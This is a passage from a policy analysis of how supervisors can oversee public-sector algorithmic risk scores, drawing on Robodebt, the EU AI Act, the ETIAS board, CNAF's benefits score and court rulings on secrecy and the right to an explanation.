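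Overall figures also hid differences between types of job. Women made up similar shares of registered candidates (51.5%) and of those hired (49.8%). But for full-time jobs, 9.0% of women reached a shortlist compared with 11.9% of men, while for part-time jobs the rates were nearly equal. A risk score can likewise be fair on average but treat, say, self-employed women much worse than self-employed men.

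Galdón-Clavell could measure these gaps but not trace them to a cause, because the agency had kept few records of how staff made their choices. Staff could filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency didn't record whether they did. It also didn't keep the search terms, the reasons for rejecting candidates, or lists of the people each search left out. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were absent from the data. Without better records, an auditor who arrives after five years can't tell whether they never registered, staff filtered them out, or someone deleted them while cleaning the data.

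Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring in addition to periodic audits. She works for Eticas, which carries out audits of this kind, so she has an interest in demand for them. But the Barcelona figures support her recommendation, and the agency could have calculated the yearly gap itself from data it already had.

### What the AI Act requires during use

The EU's AI Act will make some of this monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems. The requirement starts in December 2027 for new systems in areas such as benefits and policing. The Act divides the work between the developer and the public body that uses the system.

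A high-risk system must automatically record events while it runs. The developer and the public body must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The public body must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the market surveillance authority.

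The developer must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The developer must also report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory risk score could count as one even if nobody suffered physical harm. If a system keeps learning after launch, the developer must reduce the risk that biased results influence later ones, as happened in the neighbouring office.

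These duties have gaps. Galdón-Clavell points out that the developer must monitor the system, but much of the data it needs comes from the public body's daily work. The two therefore need a contract that requires the public body either to share outcomes with the developer or to analyse them itself. This problem does not arise when a city builds its own model.

Six months is also a short time. A dispute over a benefit can easily last longer, and the Dutch data protection authority published its findings seven years after the tax authority started using its model. An office that kept logs only for the minimum period could not track a trend like Barcelona's. Keeping every claimant's data for years would create a privacy problem, but the office could keep full logs for a random sample of cases, with names replaced by codes, and yearly totals for the rest.

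Nobody will identify a discriminatory score as an incident until they compare groups. The Act doesn't require a random control sample, so a public body could follow its instructions and never learn how many cases its system misses, or whether it misses more in one group than another.

### Would earlier checks have caught these faults?

Many of the faults in these systems were visible, or could have been, before anyone used them:

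| Fault | Could a check before use have found it? |
|---|---|
| Nationality as a criterion in the Dutch childcare benefits model | Yes, from the list of criteria |
| Comments on appearance in Rotterdam's model | Yes, from the list of inputs |
| Bank deposits counted as income in South Africa | Yes, from the definition |
| Outdated databases in South Africa | Yes, from a checked sample |
| No bias test of the Dutch police system | Yes, from the missing test report |
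| No record of search terms in Barcelona | Yes, from a description of the process |
| Wrong referrals of older people by DWP's model | Probably, from a trial with enough older applicants |
| Reversed bias in Amsterdam's model | Only in a trial on live cases |
| Changed benefit records in Allegheny County | No |
| Changing gap between men and women in Barcelona | No |

A careful reader with the right documents and a small sample could have found six of these ten faults. Finding two more would have required a trial, and the last two appeared only over time. On this evidence, an authority with a limited budget should spend a good part of it on checks before launch.

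But the list probably overstates the value of checks before use. Journalists, courts and auditors often work from documents, so they tend to find the faults that documents reveal. Faults that develop slowly are found only where someone keeps measuring, and few offices do. Allegheny's developers noticed the change in their data because they were rebuilding the model.

An office also won't always correct a fault that a check finds. The Dutch tax authority deliberately included nationality in its model, so its own staff might well have approved the list of criteria if they had reviewed it before launch.

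## What powers and independence does a supervisor need?

The supervisor of Sweden's Social Insurance Agency concluded that the agency's model for selecting parents did not ensure equal treatment, but the agency kept using it for another seven years. The supervisor had good data but could not make the agency act.

A supervisor needs enough power and independence to deal with an office that is determined to keep a faulty system. Such an office could arrange for a friendly body to do the checking, withhold documents, or keep using the system until the inquiry is over. It could also count on the supervisor having nobody who understands the model. If all that failed, it could ignore the supervisor's report.

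### Standing up to a reluctant office

The benefit office gains from its flags because it counts every recovered overpayment as a saving. A supervisor who shares that savings target, or whom the same minister can dismiss, has a reason to be lenient with the office. SyRI's advisory group had this weakness because its members came from agencies that wanted to catch fraud. The EU's data protection authorities are a better model. By law, they choose their own staff, have a separate budget and take no instructions from government. Someone must still decide how large that budget is. In *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’*, a law student's analysis of Australian oversight, Abeyratna (2023) argues that an independent body should decide, so that a government can't underfund a supervisor that annoys it.

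A supervisor should have the power to order new tests as well as to demand existing documents and data, with a penalty for refusal. Some of the most important evidence doesn't exist until someone orders it. To measure the benefit office's recall, for example, she needs a random sample of unflagged claims to be investigated, which the office may not want to do.

She also needs to be able to act before an inquiry ends. If the inquiry takes nine months, the office will flag about 600 more honest claimants in that time. But if she shut down the whole system and the office chose the same number of claims at random, it would find about 38 overpayments instead of 150 and investigate about 712 honest people instead of 600. A narrower order may do more good, such as banning the office from counting shared addresses or from recovering money from flagged claimants until the inquiry ends. The office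 should be able to challenge any such order quickly in court.

A supervisor needs enough skilled staff to use these powers. The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine systems in 2022 and later counted 433 AI systems. At nine a year, testing each of them once would take 48 years. A supervisor does not need to test every system, but one with only a handful of technicians will have to leave most of them untested for years, and the operators will know that their systems are unlikely to be tested soon.

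Finally, the office should have to answer each finding publicly by a deadline, either by correcting the fault or by explaining why it rejects the finding. This matters most for supervisors who can't give orders. If the benefit office had to publish its reasons for keeping the shared address, a court or parliament could judge those reasons. Allegheny County could leave the ACLU's questions unanswered because the ACLU had no right to a reply.

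### Robodebt and the ombudsman who asked politely

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, calculated debts instead of risk scores, but it shows what happens to a supervisor that depends on the cooperation of the department it oversees. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. A program took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared each share with the earnings she had reported for that fortnight. If the share was higher and she couldn't show that her report was correct, the Department of Human Services demanded money back. If a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and lived on benefits for the other half, the program would count A$500 of income in every fortnight in which she had earned nothing.

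A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefit policy and had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. After many complaints, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on his own initiative on 10 January 2017 and requested documents, including legal advice, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

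A royal commission later found that Social Services had withheld information from the Ombudsman's office, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces its findings. At a meeting on 16 January, officials from the department did not mention the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice in February, the department sent the 2014 document with a new, more favourable one and said the older advice concerned a different proposal. This was false, and the department held back the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have revealed it.

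The Ombudsman could have demanded those instructions. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* explains that Australian law punished anyone who defied a formal notice from the Ombudsman but set no penalty for ignoring a request. His office only made requests, apparently because it assumed public servants would follow their code of conduct. The royal commission, by contrast, issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, and received more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). An ombudsman can't run every inquiry on that scale, but a single notice for the 2014 instructions might have been enough.

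Missing documents were only one problem with the Ombudsman's robodebt inquiry. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public* reports that the royal commission found at least seven reasons to doubt that the scheme was lawful. One was that the Ombudsman's own staff did not believe the legal advice from Social Services. The acting Ombudsman did not seek an outside opinion, and he removed a passage about legality from the draft report because he felt unable to reach a clear conclusion. The royal commission thought he should at least have left the doubts in. It concluded that the inquiry "did more harm than good" by giving the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

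Readers easily mistook the report's omissions for approval. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission still summarised the report as finding that the scheme met legislative requirements. Human Services had paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after the report appeared.

The Ombudsman's independence was also weak. A former senior official admitted to the royal commission that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman, and InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) describes evidence that the department "effectively co-wrote" the report. Abeyratna recounts that in 2019 a departmental official read the draft of a follow-up report and suggested deleting its comments on legality. A supervised office should be able to correct factual errors in a draft about itself. If the supervisor publishes the office's comments next to the final text,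 readers can see whether each change corrected an error or merely favoured the office.

Only after a lawsuit did the government concede, in the Federal Court in November 2019, that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The scheme had begun more than four years earlier. Abeyratna points out that courts have to wait for someone to sue, whereas the Ombudsman could have raised the question at any time. According to The Canberra Times, the scheme wrongfully took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

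### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, five of them about the Ombudsman. The Parliament of Australia enacted the two main ones in the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*.

The first requires agency heads and their staff to assist the Ombudsman, even in preliminary inquiries. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*, officials should now hand over everything that could reasonably be relevant, even if the Ombudsman hasn't asked for it by name. Under that rule, Social Services would have had to include the 2014 instructions.

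The second lets the Ombudsman's investigators search an agency's computer systems themselves, remotely if necessary, and makes it an offence not to give them reasonable help. An agency can refuse remote access if it would endanger the records' security, but the investigators can then inspect the records on site. The government expected agencies to partition their systems so that investigators see only relevant data. In evidence recorded by the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee, the Ombudsman objected that, after Robodebt, his office and not the agency must decide what is relevant. He is surely right, since an agency that controls the partition could hide a document almost as easily as before.

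Critics told the committee that the reform leaves the Ombudsman without power to decide complaints. The legal scholar Matthew Groves replied that the reform was a small, sensible step among larger ones, including a new appeals tribunal. By February 2026, the government had reported all five recommendations on the Ombudsman as implemented.

None of this forces an ombudsman to use his powers. Abeyratna proposes a legal duty to investigate whenever the Ombudsman reasonably suspects unlawful conduct. Such a duty would not have helped in 2017, because the Ombudsman did investigate but avoided the decisive question. A more useful rule would require a supervisor who doubts that a system is lawful to resolve the doubt or publish it.

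Punishing individuals has been slow. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had misled colleagues in 2015. It cleared the other four, including a second official whom the royal commission had accused of deceiving the Ombudsman. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial. The anti-corruption commission's handling of the case also shows that even a body with strong legal independence needs someone to check it. It initially declined to investigate, and reconsidered only after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

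### The ETIAS board that can only advise

The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board acts as a kind of supervisor for the EU's travel authorisation scheme. According to Frontex's *ETIAS/EES*, its mandate is to carry out regular appraisals, make recommendations to the Screening Board and support that board's work. The Screening Board may consult it on the screening rules and risk indicators. The regulation requires the Screening Board to consider the recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them.

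The Guidance Board's five members represent Frontex's fundamental rights officer, an advisory forum attached to Frontex, the EU's fundamental rights agency and two data protection bodies. Frontex also houses the unit that writes the risk indicators. The board's chair comes from Germany's data protection authority, and its deputy chair works in Frontex's Fundamental Rights Office. This is an odd arrangement for a body that has to judge Frontex's work, although the office has its own guarantees of independence and an insider may spot problems that others would miss.

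The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board published its first annual report in August 2024 (eucrim, *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*). In June 2025 it discussed the criteria for assessing indicators before use (FRA, *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*). It has also warned that nationality and residence can stand in for race. In November 2025 it issued guidance on the right to challenge a refusal in court. *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025) summarises this guidance, which calls for clear reasons, access to the file, and openness when a decision relies on sensitive data or profiling by an algorithm.

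The visible results are modest so far. In December 2025, national authorities and EU agencies were still examining the guidance. Nationality and residence remain on the list of permitted data, which only the EU's legislators can change. But ETIAS hasn't started, so there are no refusals yet to show whether officials follow the advice.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which has a seat on the advisory board, has binding powers and can order Frontex to stop unlawful processing. It also enforces the AI Act against EU bodies and may fine them, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The advisory board's advice would carry more weight if the Screening Board had to publish a reasoned answer to it before introducing an indicator. The EDPS would then know which disputes deserved its attention.

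### Who can see what, and who can give orders

The main kinds of supervisor in Europe compare roughly as follows, though national laws differ:

| Supervisor | What it can see | When it acts | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer inside the authority | The authority's processing of personal data | Before and during use | Nothing, but it advises and reports to top management |
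| Data protection authority | Personal data, related information, premises and equipment | When an office consults it, after a complaint, or on its own initiative | Corrections, a ban on processing, and in some countries fines on public bodies |
| Audit institution | Files and systems across government | Mostly during or after use | Usually nothing, but it reports to parliament |
| Ombudsman | Files that bear on a complaint or inquiry | After a complaint or on its own initiative | Usually nothing, but it recommends |
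| AI market surveillance authority | Documentation, data sets and, as a last resort, source code of high-risk AI | Mostly after launch | Corrections or withdrawal |
| Court | What the parties submit or the court makes them disclose | After someone sues | Annulment of a decision and, in some countries, of the rule behind it |

The internal officer is the only supervisor likely to hear about a system while it is still being planned, but has the least power to prevent it. EU law forbids the authority to dismiss the officer for doing the job, but does not require it to follow the officer's advice. Courts can end a scheme, as judges in The Hague ended SyRI, but often only years after it began. Audit institutions and ombudsmen can examine a whole system without waiting for a lawsuit, but they depend more than the other supervisors on the authority having a duty to answer them.

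Data protection authorities come closest to meeting all the requirements, but their mandate is limited to personal data. They can object to outdated addresses or a discriminatory criterion. It is harder for them to challenge a system that is merely wasteful, with poor precision, which an auditor is better placed to criticise.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities unusually detailed technical access. The developer of a high-risk system must give them its documentation and the data sets used for training, validation and testing, through remote access where appropriate. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have either exhausted the tests and checks based on the other material or found them insufficient. An authority therefore has to test a system before reading its code, although reading the code first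 would be a better way to find rules that rarely apply.

If a system breaks the rules, the authority can require its operator to correct or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days. For policing, migration and border control, the authority must be as independent as a data protection authority. For benefits, the Act requires impartial supervision in general terms, which leaves governments freer to choose a body close to a ministry. Italy's 2025 AI law, for example, gave market surveillance to the national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister.

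As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain any documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. If the documents don't show whether someone's rights were violated, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The Act doesn't let them stop a system, so they need powers from other laws to do that.

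The Commission's draft of the 2026 Omnibus would have made these bodies request the documents from the market surveillance authority instead of directly from the developer or the public body. This would spare offices duplicate requests, but an equality body would depend on another authority's speed and goodwill. Anyone planning to use the power should check the final adopted wording.

The Omnibus also gave the European Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for law enforcement, border management, the courts and certain other high-risk uses, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms that national authorities supervise those. Most risk scores are computed from tables of records without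 a general-purpose model, so national authorities would supervise them in any case.

Many of these authorities had not been formally designated when the Omnibus was adopted, although EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name them. On 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine countries had designated both of the required types of authority, twelve had done so partly or had plans, and six had designated none. All 27 had named their fundamental rights bodies. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight countries. By contrast, CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* says that every country has complied. The law firm may be counting the many existing bodies that check products such as machinery or medical devices, few of which would inspect a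 benefit office.

The Act requires countries to give their authorities adequate funds and staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and to report on these resources every two years. The published counts cover only the designation of authorities, so they don't show whether those authorities have enough money. The authorities will have little to enforce against a benefit office until the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, so governments have some time to hire people.

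### One specialist or several generalists?

Robodebt is a strong argument against relying on general supervisors. The preface to the royal commission's report names four institutions that failed to hinder the scheme: the Ombudsman, the information commissioner, the office that coordinates government legal services and the appeals tribunal. Each had some of the evidence, but none was responsible for the whole. Members of the tribunal had ruled in individual cases that income averaging could not prove a debt, but the tribunal did not publish these first-instance decisions, so other people with the same problem couldn't learn of them.

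The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a body, new or existing, with the power to audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness and bias. The 2025 Act did not create one. A specialist body could employ enough technicians to test difficult models and would see the same faults recur in different agencies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the plans that governments had announced by mid-2025, found market surveillance divided among many bodies instead. In the preamble to the Omnibus, as published by the Council of the European Union, authorities are asked to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations.

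Yet a specialised AI supervisor might have missed Robodebt entirely, because the scheme used simple arithmetic (dividing by 26) rather than artificial intelligence. A competent lawyer could have found its basic fault without seeing any code. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, identify a similar gap in Europe, where a system outside the high-risk class escapes the strict duties even if its effects on people are severe. A government could also disable a single supervisor with one bad appointment or budget cut. And one supervisor can catch what another misses, as the Dutch data protection authority did in the childcare benefits scandal after years of court cases.

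The stronger arrangement leaves the general supervisors their powers and gives them a shared technical unit that any of them can ask for a test. An ombudsman with a legal doubt or an auditor with odd figures would then not need a data science team. One body should also keep track of every inquiry into a system, so that four institutions can't each assume that another is dealing with it. The AI Act goes some way towards this by giving fundamental rights bodies the right to request tests. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) also shows that data protection law continues to apply alongside the Act, so data protection authorities keep their own powers. However, in the six countries that had named no authority by June 2026, equality bodies had nobody to ask for a test.

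## How much can be kept secret, and from whom?

Even a supervisor with strong powers will meet offices that call their criteria confidential. The Dutch State did so with SyRI's criteria because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions told IBTimes UK that some criteria in its trial model for Universal Credit must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Vendors argue that they own their models, and police and border agencies fear warning the people they are looking for. These concerns are real, but none of them justifies withholding all information about a system from everyone.

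### Would claimants game a published score?

Gaming a score means changing what one reports or does to avoid a flag, without correcting whatever the office is looking for. Whether publishing a criterion invites gaming depends on how easily people can alter it, and on whether they would be obeying the rules by doing so. The benefit office's four criteria differ in both respects:

| Criterion | How a claimant could avoid the points | Likely effect of publishing it |
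|---|---|---|
| New bank account | Keep using the old account | Weakens the criterion, because this costs nothing |
| Changing income | Hardly possible if employers report the wages | Almost none |
| Shared address | Move out, or falsely register elsewhere | Weakens it somewhat, though both carry a cost or a risk |
| Missed appointment | Attend | More people attend |

The office's strongest case for secrecy concerns the new bank account criterion. Five of the seven flagged combinations include a new account, and in three of those five, a claimant who kept her old account would escape the flag. Before it publishes anything, the office can calculate the most it could lose. Suppose 60 of its 200 correct flags depend on the new account. If all 60 claimants learned of the criterion and avoided it, the office would find only 140 overpayments and its recall would fall from 40% to 28%, which would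 be a serious loss. If only five correct flags depended on the account, recall would fall no lower than 39%, so secrecy would protect very little.

Telling claimants that missed appointments add a point to their risk score should improve attendance, but a claimant with an undeclared job can avoid the point by attending every appointment. Publication helps most when it leads people to obey the rule that the score is meant to enforce. For example, if claimants knew that reporting a pay rise late added points, they would report it on time. Publication can also save work, because a lodger who knows that a shared address counts against her can send in her tenancy agreement before anyone asks.

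Gaming a risk score requires intent, and many people with overpayments have simply made a mistake. CNAF, the French fund that pays family benefits to 13.8 million households, scores them for the risk of large overpayments. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), only 7% of the checks triggered by the score in 2024 found fraud. Investigators may have missed some fraud, but a claimant who misread a form has no reason to game the score if she doesn't know she made an error.

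Some of the best evidence of gaming comes from outside fraud detection. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) studies a Colombian poverty score that qualified households for social programmes if it fell below a cut-off. After local officials learned the formula, a suspicious cluster of households appeared just below the cut-off. The cluster was larger where local elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were involved and that hiding the formula from the public would not have prevented the manipulation.

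*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya with decision rules based on people's behaviour. Rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change worked better than conventional rules. An office that wants to publish its criteria can therefore choose criteria based on behaviour that is hard to change.

CNAF largely did this, though it gave ethical reasons. Before it published its new model in January 2026, it excluded nearly all data on behaviour, such as phone calls and visits to its website, which people can easily change. Most of the remaining data, such as whether someone receives a certain benefit or has a child over 19, is hard to change without giving up money or lying about one's family.

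One exception concerns income declarations, which CNAF now fills in with data from employers and which claimants can correct. In minutes of its ethics committee, CNAF (2025) notes that two downward corrections of €150 each multiply the risk of a large, lasting overpayment by 2.9. A cheat who reads this can stop after one correction, but then gains less. Publication may also discourage claimants from correcting pre-filled income that really is too high. The minutes describe downward corrections as rare and mostly wrong, so this should affect few people.

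CNAF is well placed to find out whether publication leads to gaming, because it checks a random sample of 6,000 households every year. If people have learned to avoid high scores, more of the large overpayments in that sample should be in households with low scores. CNAF reports that detected fraud rose from €449.2 million in 2024 to €508.8 million in 2025, but these figures can't be used to measure the effect of publication, because nobody outside CNAF could read the new code until 2026.

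### Trade secrets and security

EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor that has spent years developing a model may reasonably fear that a rival will copy it, but the weights in a points table that an office wrote for its own use hardly fit that definition. Even when an office buys a model, it often sets the cut-off itself, and the vendor did not create the claimant's data.

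Security work has a stronger claim to secrecy, since organised criminals may study a published rule and adapt within days. If border police announced that they look for one-way tickets bought in cash, smugglers would buy return tickets with a card. Suspects who learn that they have been flagged may also destroy evidence. That danger usually passes when the investigation ends, so it justifies delaying disclosure more easily than withholding it permanently.

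Neither argument for secrecy justifies withholding figures on how well a system works. The invented office wrongly flags 18.9% of honest claimants in group B, but a claimant can't use that figure to lower her score, and a rival vendor can't use it to rebuild the model. An office can therefore usually publish its error rates by group, its precision and the number of people it flags, even if it has good reason to withhold the model's weights.

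### Four audiences

A reason for withholding information from the public often doesn't apply to a supervisor. For example, an agency might keep a model's weights secret so that benefit claimants can't use them to avoid being flagged, but a data protection inspector isn't inspecting the system to protect a claim.

| Reason for secrecy | The public | The person scored | The supervisor | The court |
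|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Can justify withholding criteria that are cheap to alter | Weaker, because she can't change a score that already exists | No reason to withhold | No reason to withhold |
| Trade secret | Can justify withholding code and weights | Can limit the detail, but not rule out an explanation | No reason to withhold, given a duty of confidentiality | No reason to withhold, though the court can limit who else sees them |
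| Security | Can justify withholding specific indicators | Can justify a delay, and sometimes lasting secrecy | Only a reason to use vetted staff | Only a reason for a closed procedure |

Telling scored people something while keeping it from the public is harder than the table suggests, because people can compare their letters. Suppose the benefit office tells one claimant that she got 3 points for a shared address and 2 for a changing income. It tells another that she got 2 for a changing income, 2 for a new account and 1 for a missed appointment. Together, the two letters reveal the whole points table. The office can reveal less by stating which facts led to the flag and leaving out the points, but a determined group of claimants could still work out much of the rule.

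The law already has ways to protect secrets disclosed to supervisors and courts. Staff of data protection authorities in the EU must keep what they learn confidential. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets judges restrict access to documents, hold closed hearings and publish judgments with passages removed, provided that at least one person from each side and their lawyers can see the evidence. Judges can also examine the weights of a benefit model under similar restrictions.

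### What a person must be told

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her too great a risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given equal weight to certain data about her. But the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

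Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret allowed it to say no more, and lost in 2019. It still told the customer nothing further, so she asked a second court to enforce the ruling, and that court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. His list included the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to the customer for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted the agency to list scores calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check its answer.

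The EU court held that the GDPR gives a person subject to automated decision-making a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show her which of her data the agency used. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either to contest the result. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation.

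The case of Anna, the claimant whose lodger had moved out, shows why this is sensible. If the benefit office sent her only its points and cut-off, she would have to work out which facts it believed about her. The office could more usefully tell her that the system counted a shared address and a new bank account, and would not have flagged her without the shared address. She could then reply that the lodger had left. A separate right of access lets her see the data and check that they are correct.

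The words "actually applied" matter as much as the call for plain language. The Austrian customer had received a simple account, but it did not fit the result. The judges held that the agency had to explain how it reached the actual result, including why it differed from the one it had told her about. They also said that a system's complexity does not excuse anyone from explaining it. The court did not discuss particular explanation methods, but an authority that can offer only a plausible guess about its model will struggle to meet this standard.

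If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would endanger a business secret. The EU court rejected this because a legislature can't decide in advance how those interests balance, and because secrecy can't justify refusing all information.

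If a vendor objected to revealing the benefit office's weights, a judge could examine them in private, check that the office's account was true and let Anna learn only which facts had led to her flag. This would give her what she needed to argue her case while keeping the weights secret. It works only if the judge understands the model or, like the Austrian court, can appoint an expert who does.

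### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right applies when a decision is automated. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right for people affected by decisions that an authority takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, including decisions by officials who relied on a score. They can ask the authority for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Górski notes that lawmakers added this right late in the drafting.

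A person has the right under Article 86 only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most types of high-risk system but not those in critical infrastructure. EU or national law can create exceptions that comply with EU law, and Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already grants such a right. The article has no procedure of its own for testing a claim of secrecy.

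A claimant who loses her benefit after a flagged review would have a strong claim under Article 86, but a claimant cleared by the reviewer may have none, because the office could argue that a request for payslips doesn't affect her significantly. In the invented benefit office, reviewers clear 800 of the 1,000 flagged people. Article 86 is also unlikely to help people scored by a hand-written points table, or to be of much practical use to anyone before the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

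### France's family benefits score

A French lawsuit over CNAF's score depends partly on whether the stronger GDPR right applies when an official stands between the score and the investigation. The lawsuit grew out of a dispute about secrecy. Around 2022 La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, asked for the source code, and CNAF refused on the grounds that publication would compromise its fight against fraud. Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, an interview with the group's lawyer Bastien Le Querrec, recounts what followed. In December 2022 the commission that gives opinions on access to public documents concluded that CNAF could withhold the current version but had to release older ones. CNAF handed over two old versions in 2023 and blacked out criteria that were still in use.

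The commission's compromise fits the gaming argument, since people cannot game a model that is no longer in use. The old code also let the group run simulations, which showed that scores rose as a household accumulated signs of hardship. In October 2024 a coalition, which has since grown to 25 organisations, took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025), an empirical study, calls the case exceptional and notes that little is heard in France about people contesting automated decisions.

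CNAF published the code of its new model on 15 January 2026. The model is a logistic regression, whose weights people can read, and the accompanying note explains the effect of each variable. Outsiders can now see that CNAF left out gender, nationality and address, and that receiving a minimum income or an in-work benefit raises the score. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports CNAF's explanation that these benefits produce more errors because they depend on income declared every quarter.

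Five days after publishing the code, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of the current version in court, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants' February brief. The claimants had also asked for the 2018 model, which CNAF was using when it made the decision they are challenging, and had received no reply. CNAF may describe this exchange differently. CNAF stopped using the 2018 model in January, so the commission's earlier reasoning favours releasing it.

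La Quadrature du Net also complains that CNAF hasn't released the training data. The case for making this data public is weaker. CNAF built the model from checks on 12,000 randomly chosen households, and records that detailed could identify people even without names. A supervisor or court-appointed expert could examine them without that risk.

Readable code does not show how the score affects different groups. Evidence of those effects came from an internal study that CNAF had sent to an ethics committee, which includes some of the claimants. The study compared the 5% of households with the highest scores to all households and found that recipients of several benefits were over-represented in the high-scoring group. According to the brief, CNAF disputed the reliability of its own study in court. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reports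 that the Défenseur des droits, France's public rights defender, saw grounds to presume indirect discrimination.

CNAF argues that the score is not a decision under the GDPR, because an official chooses whether to open a check. The claimants cite the EU court's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treated a credit score as a decision because others relied heavily on it. They also note that CNAF sorts its lists by score and that officials check nearly all the files in the top 1%. In November 2025, a working group of CNAF's ethics committee warned that a court could classify the process as automated if it finds the score decisive, according to minutes published by CNAF (2025).

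The claimants add that a score with no significant effect on who is checked would be unnecessary, and so unlawful. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a score can strongly influence whom officials select without each check seriously affecting the person. Much therefore depends on how serious the checks are, and CNAF carries out a third of its score-led checks on site. If the court agrees with the claimants, people the score flags could demand the kind of explanation the Austrian customer won.

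The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU court so that the answer would apply across Europe, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). In *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), the Syndicat des avocats de France expected a public hearing in the spring of 2026. There was no sign of a judgment by early October.

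### Two American rulings on secret scores

American judges have dealt with vendors' secrets very differently. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, who was sentenced to six years in prison after the judge received a report that included high-risk scores from COMPAS. The vendor, Northpointe, treated the weighting of its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the scores were accurate.

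The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the scores, since it came from public records and his own answers, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the decision. For future cases, it ruled that the scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports to carry warnings, including one that the vendor doesn't reveal how it calculates the scores.

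Checking the inputs is useful, but it would not have helped Ben, the farm worker whose data were correct but who was flagged because of a doubtful criterion. A warning doesn't solve this problem, because a judge who has been advised to be cautious still doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low.

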